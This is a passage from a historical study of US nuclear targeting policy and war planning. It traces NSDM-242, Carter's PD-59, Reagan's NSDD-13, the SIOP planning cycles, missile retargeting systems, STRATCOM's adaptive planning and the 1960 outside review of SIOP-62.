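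The proposal's 200 weapons were 8 percent of the 2,500 in the smallest SIOP option, so people who worked on the SIOP would have considered it limited. Kissinger was presumably thinking about how it would look to Soviet leaders.

The 1977 report suggests that planners kept producing such attacks because they had well-developed ways to measure military effectiveness, but nobody had given them useful criteria for judging whether an attack would persuade a government to negotiate. They therefore designed most of the options to help win a regional battle. The Chiefs confirmed this, and described the options as support for military campaigns that would complement conventional forces. To learn more about the political side, the Chiefs and Pentagon civilians ran simulated crises in the Middle East and northeast Asia. Most participants found these useful, but the report called for a better way to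 connect political aims with military plans.

### Could a small strike stay small?

Schlesinger supported limited options before he became defense secretary. As chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in June 1972, he argued that small strikes would require missiles accurate enough to destroy protected nuclear targets. A year later, at the Pentagon, he endorsed the interagency group's report. The report argued that because the Soviet Union could retaliate against American cities, all-out retaliation was hard to believe as a response to anything less than a massive attack on the United States, and that some allies were already losing confidence in American protection. It also argued that attacks on Soviet forces could not keep the damage low once a large war began, so limiting the damage depended on persuading Soviet leaders to stop.

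The group assumed that both sides had limited aims and would accept only limited losses. The method might not work if the Soviet Union would accept losses of any size, or had no means of pausing to reconsider. The 1977 report added that even a low chance of success was worth pursuing, because so many lives were at stake and there seemed to be no clearly better approach.

This argument holds only if the options do not make nuclear war much more likely. If every nuclear war would otherwise become total, and limited options gave each war a one-in-five chance of ending early with few deaths, they would reduce expected deaths by a fifth, provided war became no more likely. But if the options made nuclear war more than 25 percent likelier, expected deaths would rise. The interagency group thought the options need not encourage large-scale attacks, but it also saw situations in which using a few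 nuclear weapons first "may be the best course".

Members of the State Department's planning staff raised this kind of objection in a paper that Winston Lord, their director and one of Kissinger's close advisers, approved in December 1973. They accepted that flexibility was useful but worried that controlled escalation might weaken deterrence and make officials too reliant on nuclear weapons and too confident that escalation would work in very different situations. Kissinger wrote on the paper, "Good paper though I disagree with much of it."

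He thought that the Soviets "will be looking for excuses not to escalate". William Colby, the CIA director, replied at the August 1973 meeting that they might escalate because they misunderstood or misread the signs. Both could have been right, since a government that wants to avoid escalating can still mistake a small attack for the start of a large one.

In April 1973, General John Meyer, Holloway's successor in Omaha, told a visiting arms control official that he doubted the Soviets would see any attack of more than "a few missiles" as limited, particularly during a crisis. By that standard, the Iran option was much too large. Another Air Force general, Richard Yudkin, had been more hopeful in 1969. He admitted that once either side used nuclear weapons, pressure for an all-out attack would grow, but he believed the pressure against one would remain stronger.

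The interagency group's own warnings support Meyer. The group considered escalation harder to control when an attack was large, struck a superpower's homeland, or hit strategic forces. The selected attack on Soviet nuclear forces met all three conditions. The Chiefs also assumed in 1977 that the United States would normally bring its nuclear forces to a high state of readiness before executing a limited option. The higher readiness would deter a larger Soviet reply and prepare the United States for one, but Moscow could easily have seen it as preparation for a full attack.

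Nixon's directive, signed in January 1974, required the CIA to assess Soviet and Chinese reactions. That August, the agency judged that the Soviet Union would probably develop the means for some limited nuclear operations, for example in Europe or against China. It thought the Soviets less likely to accept limits in an intercontinental war. The Chiefs wrote in 1977 that there was no hard evidence on whether Soviet doctrine included limited nuclear use or would adapt to it.

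In public, the argument became confused with an argument about buying weapons. Schlesinger described the new policy to the press before Nixon had signed the directive, and emphasized attacks on military forces. Many people concluded that the United States was planning to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos and would need new weapons to do so. The 1977 report said the changes so far had not required any new weapons. But the interagency group had warned that advocates of particular weapons might use the policy to lobby for them.

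### Carter's questions in 1977

In the spring of 1977 Carter asked how the United States would conduct a limited nuclear war, whether its command system would survive, and what the limited options were for. Defense Secretary Harold Brown answered. When Brzezinski passed on Brown's answers, he described the American position as "a doctrine but with only part of the capability to implement it".

Planners had written limited options, but the president lacked much of what he would need to use them. NSDM-242 had called for exercises involving the president and his advisers, but Brzezinski said none had taken place. The Pentagon had no acceptable concept of how the president, the diplomats and the commanders would work together in a fast-moving crisis. Kissinger had received a similar warning from a Pentagon study ordered in July 1969, which found that the country could carry out a preplanned attack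 but lacked the command centers for a limited nuclear war. Officials had since made some improvements.

Brown recommended keeping NSDM-242 for the time being, since turning a new policy into a war plan would take two years or more. Carter agreed to learn more about the plans and told Brzezinski to work on the political objectives for limited options. The papers also warned that even a limited exchange could severely damage American command and communications if the Soviets aimed at them. Carter underlined the words about targeting command and control and wrote "certain target" beside them. He did not replace NSDM-242 with PD-59 until 1980.

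## Planning for a long nuclear war under Carter and Reagan

In August 1977 Carter asked for a review of how the United States targeted its nuclear weapons. Leon Sloss, a former State Department official, led the work. Brown (1978) gave Carter the results fifteen months later in *Nuclear Targeting Policy Review*. Brown wrote that the plans dealt mainly with an "essentially instantaneous all-out spasm exchange". He wanted the country to also prepare for a longer war, in which some weapons might have to survive for weeks or months before use.

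Sloss's group doubted that the existing plan would achieve its aims. The plan's first priority was to impede Soviet recovery, but the group had no confidence that the Soviet Union would take longer to recover than the United States. Attacks on the Soviet army would probably hit empty barracks, because planners had targeted only fixed installations and the troops would leave them once warned of an attack. Planners had also aimed many submarine missiles at hardened silos that these missiles had little chance of destroying.

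The group admitted it was not sure what deterred Soviet leaders. But most American intelligence analysts thought the Soviets seriously planned to survive a nuclear war and emerge with the strongest forces. The group therefore recommended making a Soviet victory look as improbable as possible to the Soviets. It offered Carter four alternatives: improve the current policy, concentrate on denying the Soviets a favorable outcome, add a real ability to limit damage to the United States, or fall back on assured destruction. Brown recommended at least the second and, if there was money, some movement toward the third.

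### What Carter ordered in PD-59

Carter signed PD-59 on 25 July 1980. The Office of the Historian's *Presidential Directive/NSC–59* reproduces all but one line of it. Carter wrote that to deter an attack, the United States needed forces that would convince any adversary that "no plausible outcome would represent a victory on any plausible definition of victory". If deterrence failed, the United States had to keep the adversary from achieving his war aims and inflict losses greater than he could accept, or at least greater than his gains. Brown had named this policy the *countervailing strategy* in January 1979.

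A US attack could badly damage the Soviet Union without preventing it from achieving its war aims. If the Soviet army had already overrun West Germany, destroying Soviet factories would inflict heavy losses but would not reverse the conquest.

Carter ordered planners to cover four classes of military target and to prepare attacks on the Soviet political leadership and general industry. A president could order these attacks at once or hold them back for a long time. Brown and his colleagues had discussed most of the practical demands in the 1978 review and at a White House meeting recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* (1979).

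| Targets in PD-59 | Weapons needed | Intelligence and communications needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces and weapon stores | More accurate warheads for hardened silos | Quick reports on which Soviet forces remained after an attack |
| Military command, communications and intelligence | More accurate warheads for a growing number of hardened sites | The locations of bunkers and of mobile and airborne command posts |
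| Other military forces, fixed and mobile | Weapons kept back until reconnaissance found the forces | Reconnaissance during the war and fast new orders |
| Industry directly supporting military operations | A separate attack on selected plants | A way to pick the key plants out of a long list |
| Political leadership | Weapons that could survive a long wait | The leaders' wartime locations |
| General industry | Weapons that could survive a long wait | Communications that still worked late in the war |

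Attacking war-supporting industry separately was meant to kill fewer people than attacking cities and industry in general. Even so, the Pentagon official Walter Slocombe estimated 10 to 15 million deaths if planners did not try to avoid them.

Targeting moving forces placed the greatest new demands on intelligence. A planner can choose an aiming point for a bridge years in advance, but he may have only hours to find and attack an armored division on the road. Brzezinski (1980), in *The Carter Transformation of Our Strategic Doctrine*, called the necessary ability "look-shoot-look", meaning that commanders would find a target, strike it and then check the result. Carter also wanted staffs in the military commands and in Washington who could write new plans at short notice during a war.

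The secure reserve was to grow over the next two years. In 1978 most of its provisional targets were low-priority economic ones. Sloss's group thought the reserve's survival mattered more than its targets, since nobody could realistically choose them before a war.

Submarines were an obvious place to keep such a reserve, but an attack order might not reach them. In April 1979 the Joint Chiefs had briefed senior officials on sending the order from airborne command posts. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* (1979), success was "very uncertain", though some fairly cheap improvements would help a good deal.

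### Three officials, three reasons

Brown, Brzezinski and Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, all supported the new policy but disagreed about why it would work. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) describes a meeting on 4 April 1979 at which Brzezinski argued that having only plans for all-out war made such a war more likely. He had visited SAC in 1977 and was "appalled" at how inflexible its plans were, according to the CIA's *Meeting with NSC Staff (9/14/79) re Strategic Force Policy and Crisis Warning* (1979). Yet he agreed with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance that the threat to the Soviet population deterred Moscow most.

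Brown disagreed, probably because he put more weight on threatening Soviet forces and leaders. But he told the meeting on 26 April that he placed "little stock in many controlled war scenarios". He worried that if the Soviets were much better prepared for a long war, the United States would be nervous and weak in a crisis.

Odom was the most hopeful about keeping a nuclear war limited. He expected leaders on both sides to realize how vulnerable they were and how few weapons they had. He thought they would not waste those weapons on cities, and that "days and weeks will pass as we try to locate worthy targets". He would have liked to abolish the SIOP and have a national staff write plans as needed, but he included pre-planned options in his draft so as not to "shock the SIOP people and SAC".

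Brzezinski (1980) also gave Carter a reason to sign the directive that did not depend on how a war would go. In *Nuclear Employment Policy*, he told Carter that Brown could refer to it in public to complicate Soviet planning. It would also help convince Moscow and the allies that the United States would not be paralyzed in a crisis "between cataclysmic options and capitulation". This required the Soviets to believe the policy, whether or not the planners in Omaha could carry it out.

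Marshall Shulman, the State Department's leading expert on the Soviet Union, questioned the premise that Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war. He thought American officials might be relying too much on Soviet military writing, and that a Soviet reader of American military writing could reach the same conclusion about the United States. Later studies support him, indicating that Soviet military leaders thought neither side could win and had no working definition of victory. The threat to Soviet forces may still have had some effect, because a government that does not expect to win can still want to keep its army. But there was less reason to think that threatening Soviet cities was not enough to deter Soviet leaders.

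Other critics worried about how the policy would affect a crisis. Herbert Scoville, a former official, feared that less terrible options would weaken the inhibition against using nuclear weapons. Shulman thought that aiming at Soviet leaders and command centers would make Moscow feel more vulnerable and make the nuclear balance less stable. Odom and his colleague General Jasper Welch themselves objected to the option to launch land-based missiles on warning of an attack, which the directive required at Brown's insistence. They considered this option "operationally a very dangerous thing".

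Most of the State Department could not raise its objections in time. Edmund Muskie, who had succeeded Vance as secretary of state, learned about PD-59 from the newspapers. Brzezinski had kept the department out of the drafting, arguing that targeting was military contingency planning. Diplomats replied that a policy on when and how to use nuclear weapons was also foreign policy.

### The trouble with targeting leaders

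When the press reported PD-59, Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would be left to "turn off the war" if the United States destroyed the Soviet command centers. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, had raised a similar problem at the meeting on 26 April 1979, asking whether it was wise to destroy Moscow's ability to hold its forces back, since the remaining forces might strike automatically once the top leaders were gone.

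Brown answered that it depended on how the war had gone. If the Soviets had kept a large reserve, destroying their command system could make that reserve harder to use. General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the plans already included attacks on the leadership that a president could order or withhold. It was uncertain whether the leaders would still be there when the weapons arrived.

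PD-59 dealt with Aaron's problem by allowing a president to postpone the attack on the political leadership. But Brown thought an attack on the leaders and their communications would have to come very early in the war to succeed. An early attack might leave nobody to negotiate with, while a president who waited probably would not know where to aim if he later decided to attack. Better intelligence could have eased this problem, but in 1979 American analysts were still discovering Soviet bunkers that had existed for years.

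### From PD-59 to "must prevail"

Reagan replaced PD-59 with *National Security Decision Directive Number 13* (NSDD-13) in October 1981. The new directive reuses many sentences from Carter's, so the differences are easy to find.

| Subject | PD-59 (1980) | NSDD-13 (1981) |
|---|---|---|
| If deterrence fails | The adversary must not "achieve his war aims" and must lose more than he gains | The United States and its allies "must prevail" |
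| Soviet victory | No outcome should look like one | Deny a military victory "at any level of conflict" |
| Ending the war | Bargain for terms "as favorable as practical" | Force Moscow to seek an early end on terms "favorable to the United States" |
| Military targets | Four categories, without a ranking | Ranked with the other targets in order of priority for weapons |
| Leadership and general industry | Attack promptly or after a long delay | Plan for a long delay, so that Moscow still has something to lose |
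| Launch on warning | Do not rely on it, but prepare an option for vulnerable missiles | Do not rely on it, but keep Moscow uncertain |

Reagan's standard required the United States to succeed, whereas Carter's required only that the enemy fail, which could happen even if the United States failed too. Carter's phrase "as favorable as practical" also allowed a president to accept poor terms if he could get no better ones. Reagan's directive has no such qualification.

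Reagan's instructions for fighting the war differed less from Carter's. He defined the task as denying the Soviets a military victory and making them seek an early end to the war, which was close to what Carter wanted. But Reagan was more definite about restraint. Carter let planners prepare either a prompt or a delayed attack on leaders and industry, while Reagan told them to design those attacks for a long delay. He reasoned that Moscow, with its leaders and industry still at risk, would have "a strong incentive" to end the war before making an all-out attack on American cities.

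### What a planner could do with "prevail"

NSDD-13 does not define "prevailing," a term for which Hickey had an official definition in 1959, but a planner could still get a list of targets from it. The planner would assign weapons first to nuclear forces and their command systems, then to the political and military leadership, other military forces, industry directly supporting military operations, and finally the wider economy.

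The directive specified no damage level comparable to Schlesinger's 70 percent of the war-supporting economy, so the defense secretary would have to supply one. It also set no stopping point. The war was supposed to end when Soviet leaders accepted terms favorable to the United States, and a planner in Omaha could not calculate when that would happen. He could only hold some weapons in reserve for the president and spare some Soviet leaders and cities so that the Soviets still had something to protect.

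A planner could reasonably measure success by the warheads each side has left, since Sloss's group had recommended reserves "superior or at least comparable" to the Soviet Union's. In a hypothetical example, the United States has 3,000 warheads and the Soviet Union has 1,000, including 200 on single-warhead missiles in silos. The planner aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying it. The 400 warheads destroy 150 missiles on average.

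| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| American warheads | 3,000 | 2,600 |
| Soviet warheads | 1,000 | 850 |
| American lead | 2,000 | 1,750 |
| American warheads per Soviet warhead | 3.00 | 3.06 |

The attack improves the ratio but reduces the lead. If the planner counts American lives, the attack looks much better, provided the missiles are still in their silos. The word "prevail" does not specify which measure to use. Sloss's group had faced the same problem in 1978, when it could not settle how many weapons to use against Soviet nuclear forces and how many to keep.

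### New guidance and SIOP-6

Brown signed a new NUWEP on 24 October 1980, eleven days before Carter lost the election. It required planners to divide targets into "building blocks", groups of similar targets that a president could attack separately or together. Ten blocks would allow 1,023 different attacks. A Pentagon analyst, Eugene Durbin, had already asked how many options a president could be expected to understand.

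Brown had warned in 1978 that planners probably could not build a SIOP by combining blocks arbitrarily, because the attacks affected one another. For example, if the weapons in one block cleared a path through the air defenses for the bombers in another, a president who ordered only the second block could lose many of those bombers.

NSDD-13 influenced Weinberger's NUWEP of July 1982, which guided SIOP-6, the war plan of the 1980s. Censors removed the target categories from the released copy of Brown's NUWEP. No official total for the targets or options in SIOP-6 is publicly available, and the closest figures are counts of different things.

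| Date | What the figure counts | Figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Installations in the full preemptive attack | 6,500 | Historical account by the National Security Archive |
| April 1979 | Targets and weapons in each option | Censored | Official briefing |
| February 1982 | Bombers and land-based missiles in a major attack | Hundreds, perhaps over 1,000 | Historian's estimate |
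| April 1991 | Eastern European targets already removed | About 1,000 | Press report of a Pentagon review |

The target base is the list of all potential targets, and no single option has to include all of them. The 6,500 installations of 1971 therefore cannot be the baseline for measuring the target base's growth.

Still, several changes lengthened the target list. The Soviets were building more hardened command sites, and analysts were finding older, previously unknown ones. Planners were also looking for more military targets that would still be worth striking after troops had left their bases. When enough weapons were available, Sloss's group wanted at least one weapon aimed at every target that threatened the United States or its allies with nuclear attack.

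Removing China did not necessarily make the attack smaller. The 1974 rule required a weapon on industry in each of 125 Chinese urban areas, which took many weapons, although more than half of China's industry was in 25 cities. In 1979 Brown proposed using most of those weapons against the Soviet Union instead. Odom and Welch (1980) drafted a sentence in *Nuclear Employment PD* moving China to the reserve force. Censors have withheld a line at the same place in the published version of PD-59.

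Reagan received his first full briefing on the SIOP on 26 February 1982, before the new guidance took effect. The outline in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* lists leadership first among the targets, followed by nuclear forces, conventional forces and industry. The president had major attack options, smaller selected options within them, and even smaller basic options. But commanders had to prepare additional forces before they could carry out the selected or basic options. In a surprise attack, he could immediately order only the major options, a launch under attack, or withholds.

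Some of these choices existed mostly on paper. Frank Miller, a Pentagon official who worked on nuclear strategy, said the planning staff had defined "city" in a way that meant an attack intended to spare cities would still have destroyed them. He also said Soviet leaders could not have distinguished a limited American attack from a major one. Limited options became available only in the late 1980s, after Weinberger insisted on them.

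### Did the planners fail to deliver selectivity?

Odom wrote that NSDD-13 kept to the main lines of PD-59 but showed "less comprehension of what was needed", and that officials did almost nothing to carry out the change. There were also real equipment problems. Carter had made the choice among targets depend on communications surviving, and Brown had told him that few of the aims for a long war were possible until both the weapons and their command system could last through one.

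A large exercise in March 1982 went much the way Brown had feared. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president. According to a press account, the hotline to Moscow failed, and on the fourth day a simulated Soviet attack of 5,000 megatons killed the president. Richard Helms, a former CIA director playing the vice president, then ordered a SIOP attack, probably one of the major options. The organizers wrote the Soviet attack into the scenario, so the exercise is weak evidence about how a real war would go. But testing the SIOP and the continuity of government took precedence over practicing a long, limited war.

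Planners could also have read the directives as a request for more coverage. Carter wanted "extensive and effective coverage" of every category, and Reagan ranked the categories for assigning weapons. Neither set a maximum number of targets. Brown told the April 1979 meeting that the review was "not urging a big change in targeting policy". PD-59 also required officials to judge new weapons by whether they supported the policy. Brzezinski considered this link to weapons buying a major improvement on NSDM-242, and it gave the services a reason to ask for more accurate missiles.

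The request to cover more targets was easier to carry out than the request for limited attack options. A planner could add a newly discovered bunker to the list and assign a warhead to it with existing methods, but a limited attack that Moscow would recognize as limited required new planning methods and much better communications. A lack of equipment does not explain why the planning staff kept its definition of a city, which it could have changed without buying anything.

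## Updating the plan and retargeting the weapons

PD-59 called for staffs that could write new attack plans during a nuclear war. In peacetime, the planners in Omaha needed more than a year to write one, mainly because each sortie depended on many others.

### How one new target disturbed the rest

In a hypothetical example, analysts find a new missile site shortly before the plan takes effect. A planner targets it with a bomber he had previously assigned to strike a railway yard.

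1. The yard now needs another weapon, so he takes one from a supply depot.
2. On its new route, the bomber would pass an airfield two minutes after an American missile explodes there. He delays the bomber by ten minutes.
3. The same bomber was going to destroy a fighter base along the way, just before a second bomber flew past. He has to delay the second bomber too.
4. The missile site is upwind of a friendly country, so he recalculates the fallout there.

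The planner has changed three sorties to cover one target, and the depot no longer has a weapon assigned to it. Under SIOP-63, he might then have had to repeat the work for another attack option, in which the same aircraft had different targets.

According to the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, SIOP-63 used 1,991 aircraft and missiles when it took effect. A change to one sortie could put it in conflict with any of the other 1,990, and the plan contained almost two million pairs of sorties. Most sorties never came near each other, and a computer could find the ones that did, but each correction to the timing could create a new conflict.

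### The planning calendar

The staff wrote SIOP-62 in four months and did not want to repeat the rush. In December 1960 it calculated that it needed new guidance by 1 August 1961 to have SIOP-63 ready on 1 July 1962. In July 1961 General Power proposed using the old guidance if nothing new arrived in time. The Joint Chiefs replied that the new guidance might be a week or two late. It came on 30 October, and the staff spent the next two months working out what its general statements meant.

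The planners briefed the finished plan about eight months after receiving the guidance. Although the guidance was three months late, they postponed the plan by only one month, so they lost two of the eleven months they had wanted. They also had fewer people, because Power had cut the staff from 302 to 186 after the first plan, expecting the remaining work to be mostly upkeep.

Keeping the plan current was a large job. New weapons entered service, old ones left, and others were unavailable because of maintenance or crew shortages. Target priorities also changed quickly. The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff wrote in its history for 1972–73 that by fiscal 1967 a new plan every year was no longer enough. The staff began issuing a major revision of SIOP-4 every six months, with smaller changes in between.

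Preparing a revision took much longer than six months. Hopkins's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff SIOP-4P-5B* gives the normal cycle as 15 to 18 months. The staff therefore had two or three revisions in preparation at any time. Fifteen months before a revision took effect, the commands had to say which forces they would provide. With SIOP-5, the staff changed to one major revision a year.

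| Plan | Guidance received or planning begun | In effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIOP-62 | August 1960 | 1 April 1961 | over 7 months, including 4 to write it |
| SIOP-63 | 30 October 1961 | 1 August 1962 | 9 months |
| SIOP-5 | 15 July 1974 | 1 January 1976 | 17½ months |
| SIOP-5, revision B | August 1976 | 1 October 1977 | about 14 months |

Under this schedule, changes to the guidance had to be proposed long before a revision took effect. General Russell Dougherty, who directed the planning staff, suggested some changes on 10 September 1976, but they came too late for revision B, even though it would not take effect for more than a year.

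Computers were another bottleneck. The staff used several machines that could not do the whole job together, and people had to carry the output of one to the next. The computer specialists wanted a single system with three times the capacity. Hopkins writes that the technology existed, but the specialists were still waiting for a decision when revision B took effect. For that revision, 12 to 15 people had worked full time on new software for assigning aircraft, starting 18 months ahead.

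### From the president's signature to the missile

A president who wanted a different attack had to wait for new guidance, then for a new plan, and finally for crews to load the new targets. These delays differed widely in length for the first plan based on Nixon's directive.

| Step | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Policy review, from Kissinger's order to Nixon's signature | February 1973 – January 1974 | 11 months |
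| Nixon's signature to instructions in Omaha | 17 January – 15 July 1974 | 6 months |
| Writing SIOP-5 | 15 July 1974 – 1 January 1976 | 17½ months |
| Loading new targets into 500 Minuteman III missiles by remote control | – | 20½ hours |

Faster loading could have saved less than a day out of almost three years. But in a crisis, if planners had already written the attack the president wanted, he would only have to wait for its targets to be loaded into the missiles.

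Guidance could also stay the same for much longer than the plan. Arkin and Norris (1993), in *Nuclear Alert After the Cold War*, point out that Reagan's 1981 directive still governed the plan under Clinton. During and after a revision completed in November 1988, planners removed about 2,500 of 12,500 targets without any new national guidance. The staff could evidently make large changes on its own authority, without needing a president's approval.

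### Tapes, buffers and radio rooms

Aiming the first Minuteman missile required physical work on the missile, according to *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile* (2024). Later, technicians carried target tapes to each silo and loaded them there, so a new target list required visits to silos across several states.

In the 1970s the Air Force replaced these visits with the Command Data Buffer. Headquarters could send new coordinates to the missile wing or the launch crew, and a computer calculated the trajectory and transmitted it to the missile. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting* puts the time to retarget one Minuteman III at 25 minutes. The computers could retarget only one missile at a time in each squadron of 50, but the squadrons could work in parallel. At that rate, a squadron would take just under 21 hours, close to the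 Air Force's estimate of 20½ hours for the whole force.

The time needed to re-aim missiles for a small attack depended on how they were spread across squadrons. Re-aiming ten missiles took about 25 minutes if each was in a different squadron, but more than four hours if all ten were in the same one.

In the 1980s the Air Force began developing a replacement called REACT, at a cost of $632 million. One purpose, according to *Rapid Execution And Combat Targeting System*, was to re-aim Minuteman III at the Soviet Union's new mobile missiles. Quick loading solved only part of that problem. If it took 25 minutes to load a target and 30 minutes for the missile to fly there, a launcher driving at 20 miles an hour could move 18 miles in that time, so commanders would also need to know where it was going.

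Missiles on submarines were harder to retarget because the new data had to reach them at sea. A directive that Reagan signed in July 1985 led to the submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) Retargeting System. In 1993 Rear Admiral John Mitchell told Congress that the Navy was installing it in three phases between 1992 and 1998. It would let a submarine's radio room pass new targets directly to the system that aimed the missiles, and it would make re-aiming faster. The Navy was also improving its center at Dahlgren, Virginia, to process more targets.

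### How much of PD-59 existed when the Cold War ended

When Carter signed PD-59, the Air Force could already re-aim a single Minuteman III in less than half an hour, but the wartime planning he wanted was still far from ready at the end of 1991. The submarine system was a year away from its first phase, and a normal update of the SIOP took 14 to 18 months, according to Kristensen's *Nuclear Futures* (1998). The planners put SIOP-93 into effect on 1 June 1992, four months early, because the Soviet Union had collapsed and both sides were cutting their forces. But they made this revision in peacetime, with all the computers and communications working.

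Arkin and Norris report that in August 1992 the command in Omaha was said to be able to re-aim land-based, submarine and aircraft weapons within 30 to 40 minutes. This is the best public figure for submarines from the period, although the Navy had barely begun its improvements. It includes only the time crews needed to aim a weapon at a new target, not the time needed to choose that target, check the attack and decide what to do about the target the weapon had been covering.

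### The "living SIOP"

US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) took over the planning in June 1992 under General Lee Butler. Butler wanted to plan for wars with Russia and also with smaller countries that had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The old system was poorly suited to this. A March 1992 study found that important software for processing targets did not work south of the equator.

In December 1992 Butler's command assigned ten people to design a new planning system. They proposed a *living SIOP*, which planners would update continuously as guidance, forces and targets changed, instead of replacing one fixed plan with another. It took effect on 1 April 1994. Kristensen reports that a complete overhaul would now take six months, compared with nearly seventeen for SIOP-94.

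Nixon resigned less than four weeks after his instructions reached Omaha, so he would have left office before the plan took effect even if updating it had taken only six months. For him to see it in effect, the Pentagon would also have had to pass on his instructions much faster.

*Adaptive planning* was meant for unforeseen cases. Planners would use it to prepare small attacks quickly, with weapons that the main plan already assigned elsewhere. Butler explained that they could start from "generic targets, rather than identifying specific scenarios and specific enemies", and prepare a range of responses. They might, for example, study which weapons would suit an underground weapons plant before knowing which country it was in.

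Small attacks are also easier to plan. Ten weapons form only 45 pairs that could interfere with one another, compared with two million in SIOP-63. But if planners take those ten weapons from the main plan, they leave gaps in it, and filling the gaps means dealing with interference among its many weapons again.

The Air Force was working toward much shorter planning times. Researchers at its Rome Laboratory in New York wanted planners to be able to prepare "critical nuclear options" in days instead of months, and revise limited options in less than 30 minutes. An earlier program had aimed to produce an entire SIOP in under 24 hours and to re-aim weapons at up to 1,000 mobile targets a day. Kristensen does not report that anyone had met these goals.

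Fast loading also made some arms control gestures easy to reverse. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other. American crews removed the target data from the missiles, but they could reload it within minutes, and the targets remained in the war plan.

### STRATCOM's planning systems today

For years STRATCOM's main planning network was the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN). Welsh, writing for the Air Force, described it as a tool for planning both "deliberate and crisis nuclear scenarios". Deliberate planning is done slowly, in peacetime. One half of the network produced attack options, and the other let commanders in different places plan together. In its fiscal 2020 budget request, *Integrated Strategic Planning & Analysis Network*, the U.S. Air Force asked for $24.3 million to modernize the half that produced attack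 options, which covered nuclear and conventional attacks for national leaders and regional commanders.

The Air Force has since combined six planning programs in the Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System (SMPES). It requested $75.2 million for the system's development in fiscal 2026, up from $69.4 million the year before. The budget summary in HigherGov's *Strategic Mission Planning & Execution System (SMPES)*, published by a company that tracks government spending, lists these parts:

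| Part of SMPES | Use |
|---|---|
| Mission Planning and Analysis System | Developing nuclear and conventional attack options |
| Global Adaptive Planning Collaborative Information Environment | Planning jointly with other commands over a network, including in a crisis |
| Nuclear Planning and Execution System | Changing and executing plans in real time, from fixed or mobile sites |
| Decision Support System | Showing national leaders the situation and their possible responses when time is short |
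| Two tools for force status and survivability | Tracking which US nuclear forces are ready and which might survive an attack |

The system was still unfinished when the Air Force made the request. The Air Force planned to add more types of weapon to the first usable version and strengthen its computer security in fiscal 2025 and 2026. Defense Daily's *USAF May Recompete Software Applications for STRATCOM System* reported that the Air Force also planned to reopen some of the software contracts to competition over three years.

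These budget documents show that planners want the same system to serve for planning in both peacetime and a crisis. The documents do not list how long it takes to write a new option, so it is unclear whether STRATCOM has reached the 1990s goal of 30 minutes.

### Less time to examine an attack

Lemnitzer had admitted to Kennedy that there was no quick way to rework the plan, a weakness that faster planning fixes. With adaptive planning, a president facing an unexpected attack can ask for a response that fits it instead of choosing among attacks designed for other circumstances. The National Academy of Sciences therefore recommended adaptive planning to overcome the SIOP's rigidity. Kristensen worried that it would also give nuclear deterrence "an aura of acceptability", because small, tailored attacks are easier to contemplate.

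Faster planning leaves less time for scrutiny. In the 1970s the staff analyzed each revision near the end of the planning cycle and tested it more rigorously in a war game shortly after it took effect, so even a plan that took fifteen months to write was in force before its hardest test. An option written in half an hour would not go through a war game before a president could use it. Kissinger heard the proposal for a "limited" attack near Iran at a briefing, but during an actual invasion he might have had only minutes to object.

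A long schedule gave the staff months to find the excess fallout and try to reduce it, but it did not guarantee a careful review, as the Chiefs' approval of SIOP-63 showed.

Reviewers can do some of the work before a crisis. They can check the damage formulas and the chances of success assigned to each weapon, and they can set rules that a computer applies to every new option. Schlesinger's definition of an urban target would work well as one of these rules. But if a rule is wrong, the computer will apply it just as quickly. With the definition of "city" that Frank Miller found in the 1980s, a fast system would have produced one attack after another that counted as sparing cities but did not. Reviewers also can't check in advance which way the wind will blow on the day of an attack, or how many refugees will be on the roads.

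Continuous updating also means that the plan officials approved in January may not be the one in force in June. To see what had changed, they would need a dated copy of the approved version and a list of every change since then, including any targets whose weapons were reassigned to a new option.

In a crisis, some checking could also take place while the missiles were being retargeted. Retargeting took about 25 minutes with the Command Data Buffer, which gave someone outside the planning staff time to review the expected deaths and ask whether a smaller attack would be enough. The president would have to withhold the order to fire until he had the answer.

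## Checking the plan from outside: the reviews of 1960 and 1989–1991

In November 1960, a month before the staff in Omaha finished the first SIOP, SIOP-62, three visitors from Washington examined its work. Between 1989 and 1991, a small group of Pentagon civilians reviewed a later version. Both groups found that the plan would cause more destruction than its purposes seemed to require. SIOP-62 took effect anyway, but the second review removed well over a thousand targets.

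### Three visitors in Omaha

Eisenhower ordered the 1960 review, but the idea came from the Navy, according to Rathjens, who worked on strategic weapons for Kistiakowsky. Burke feared that SAC would use the new plan to strengthen the Air Force in its rivalry with the Navy. He arranged the visit through Kistiakowsky and the president's naval aide. Rathjens gave this account in the 1986 interview published by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, but warned that he could no longer separate what he knew in 1960 from what he had read since.

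Rathjens went alone for a couple of days, then returned with Kistiakowsky and Herbert Scoville of the CIA, who later criticized PD-59, for briefings from 3 to 5 November. They had about a week in all and got most of their information from the planners whose work they were checking.

Rathjens had reason to be wary of SAC briefings. On a visit with another committee, he had watched General Power show satellite photographs of railway spurs and roads in remote parts of the Soviet Union and say these were the beginnings of missile sites. When the visitors asked how he knew, Power could say only that he believed it.

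Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that the staff was following its directives and using intelligence effectively. He thought the plan was the best anyone could expect under the circumstances and recommended putting it into effect. His attached comments make the finding about directives less reassuring. The staff had taken its criteria from Hickey's Study 2009, which had itself "followed rather closely" SAC's earlier war plans, so SAC's work was being judged partly by SAC's own standards.

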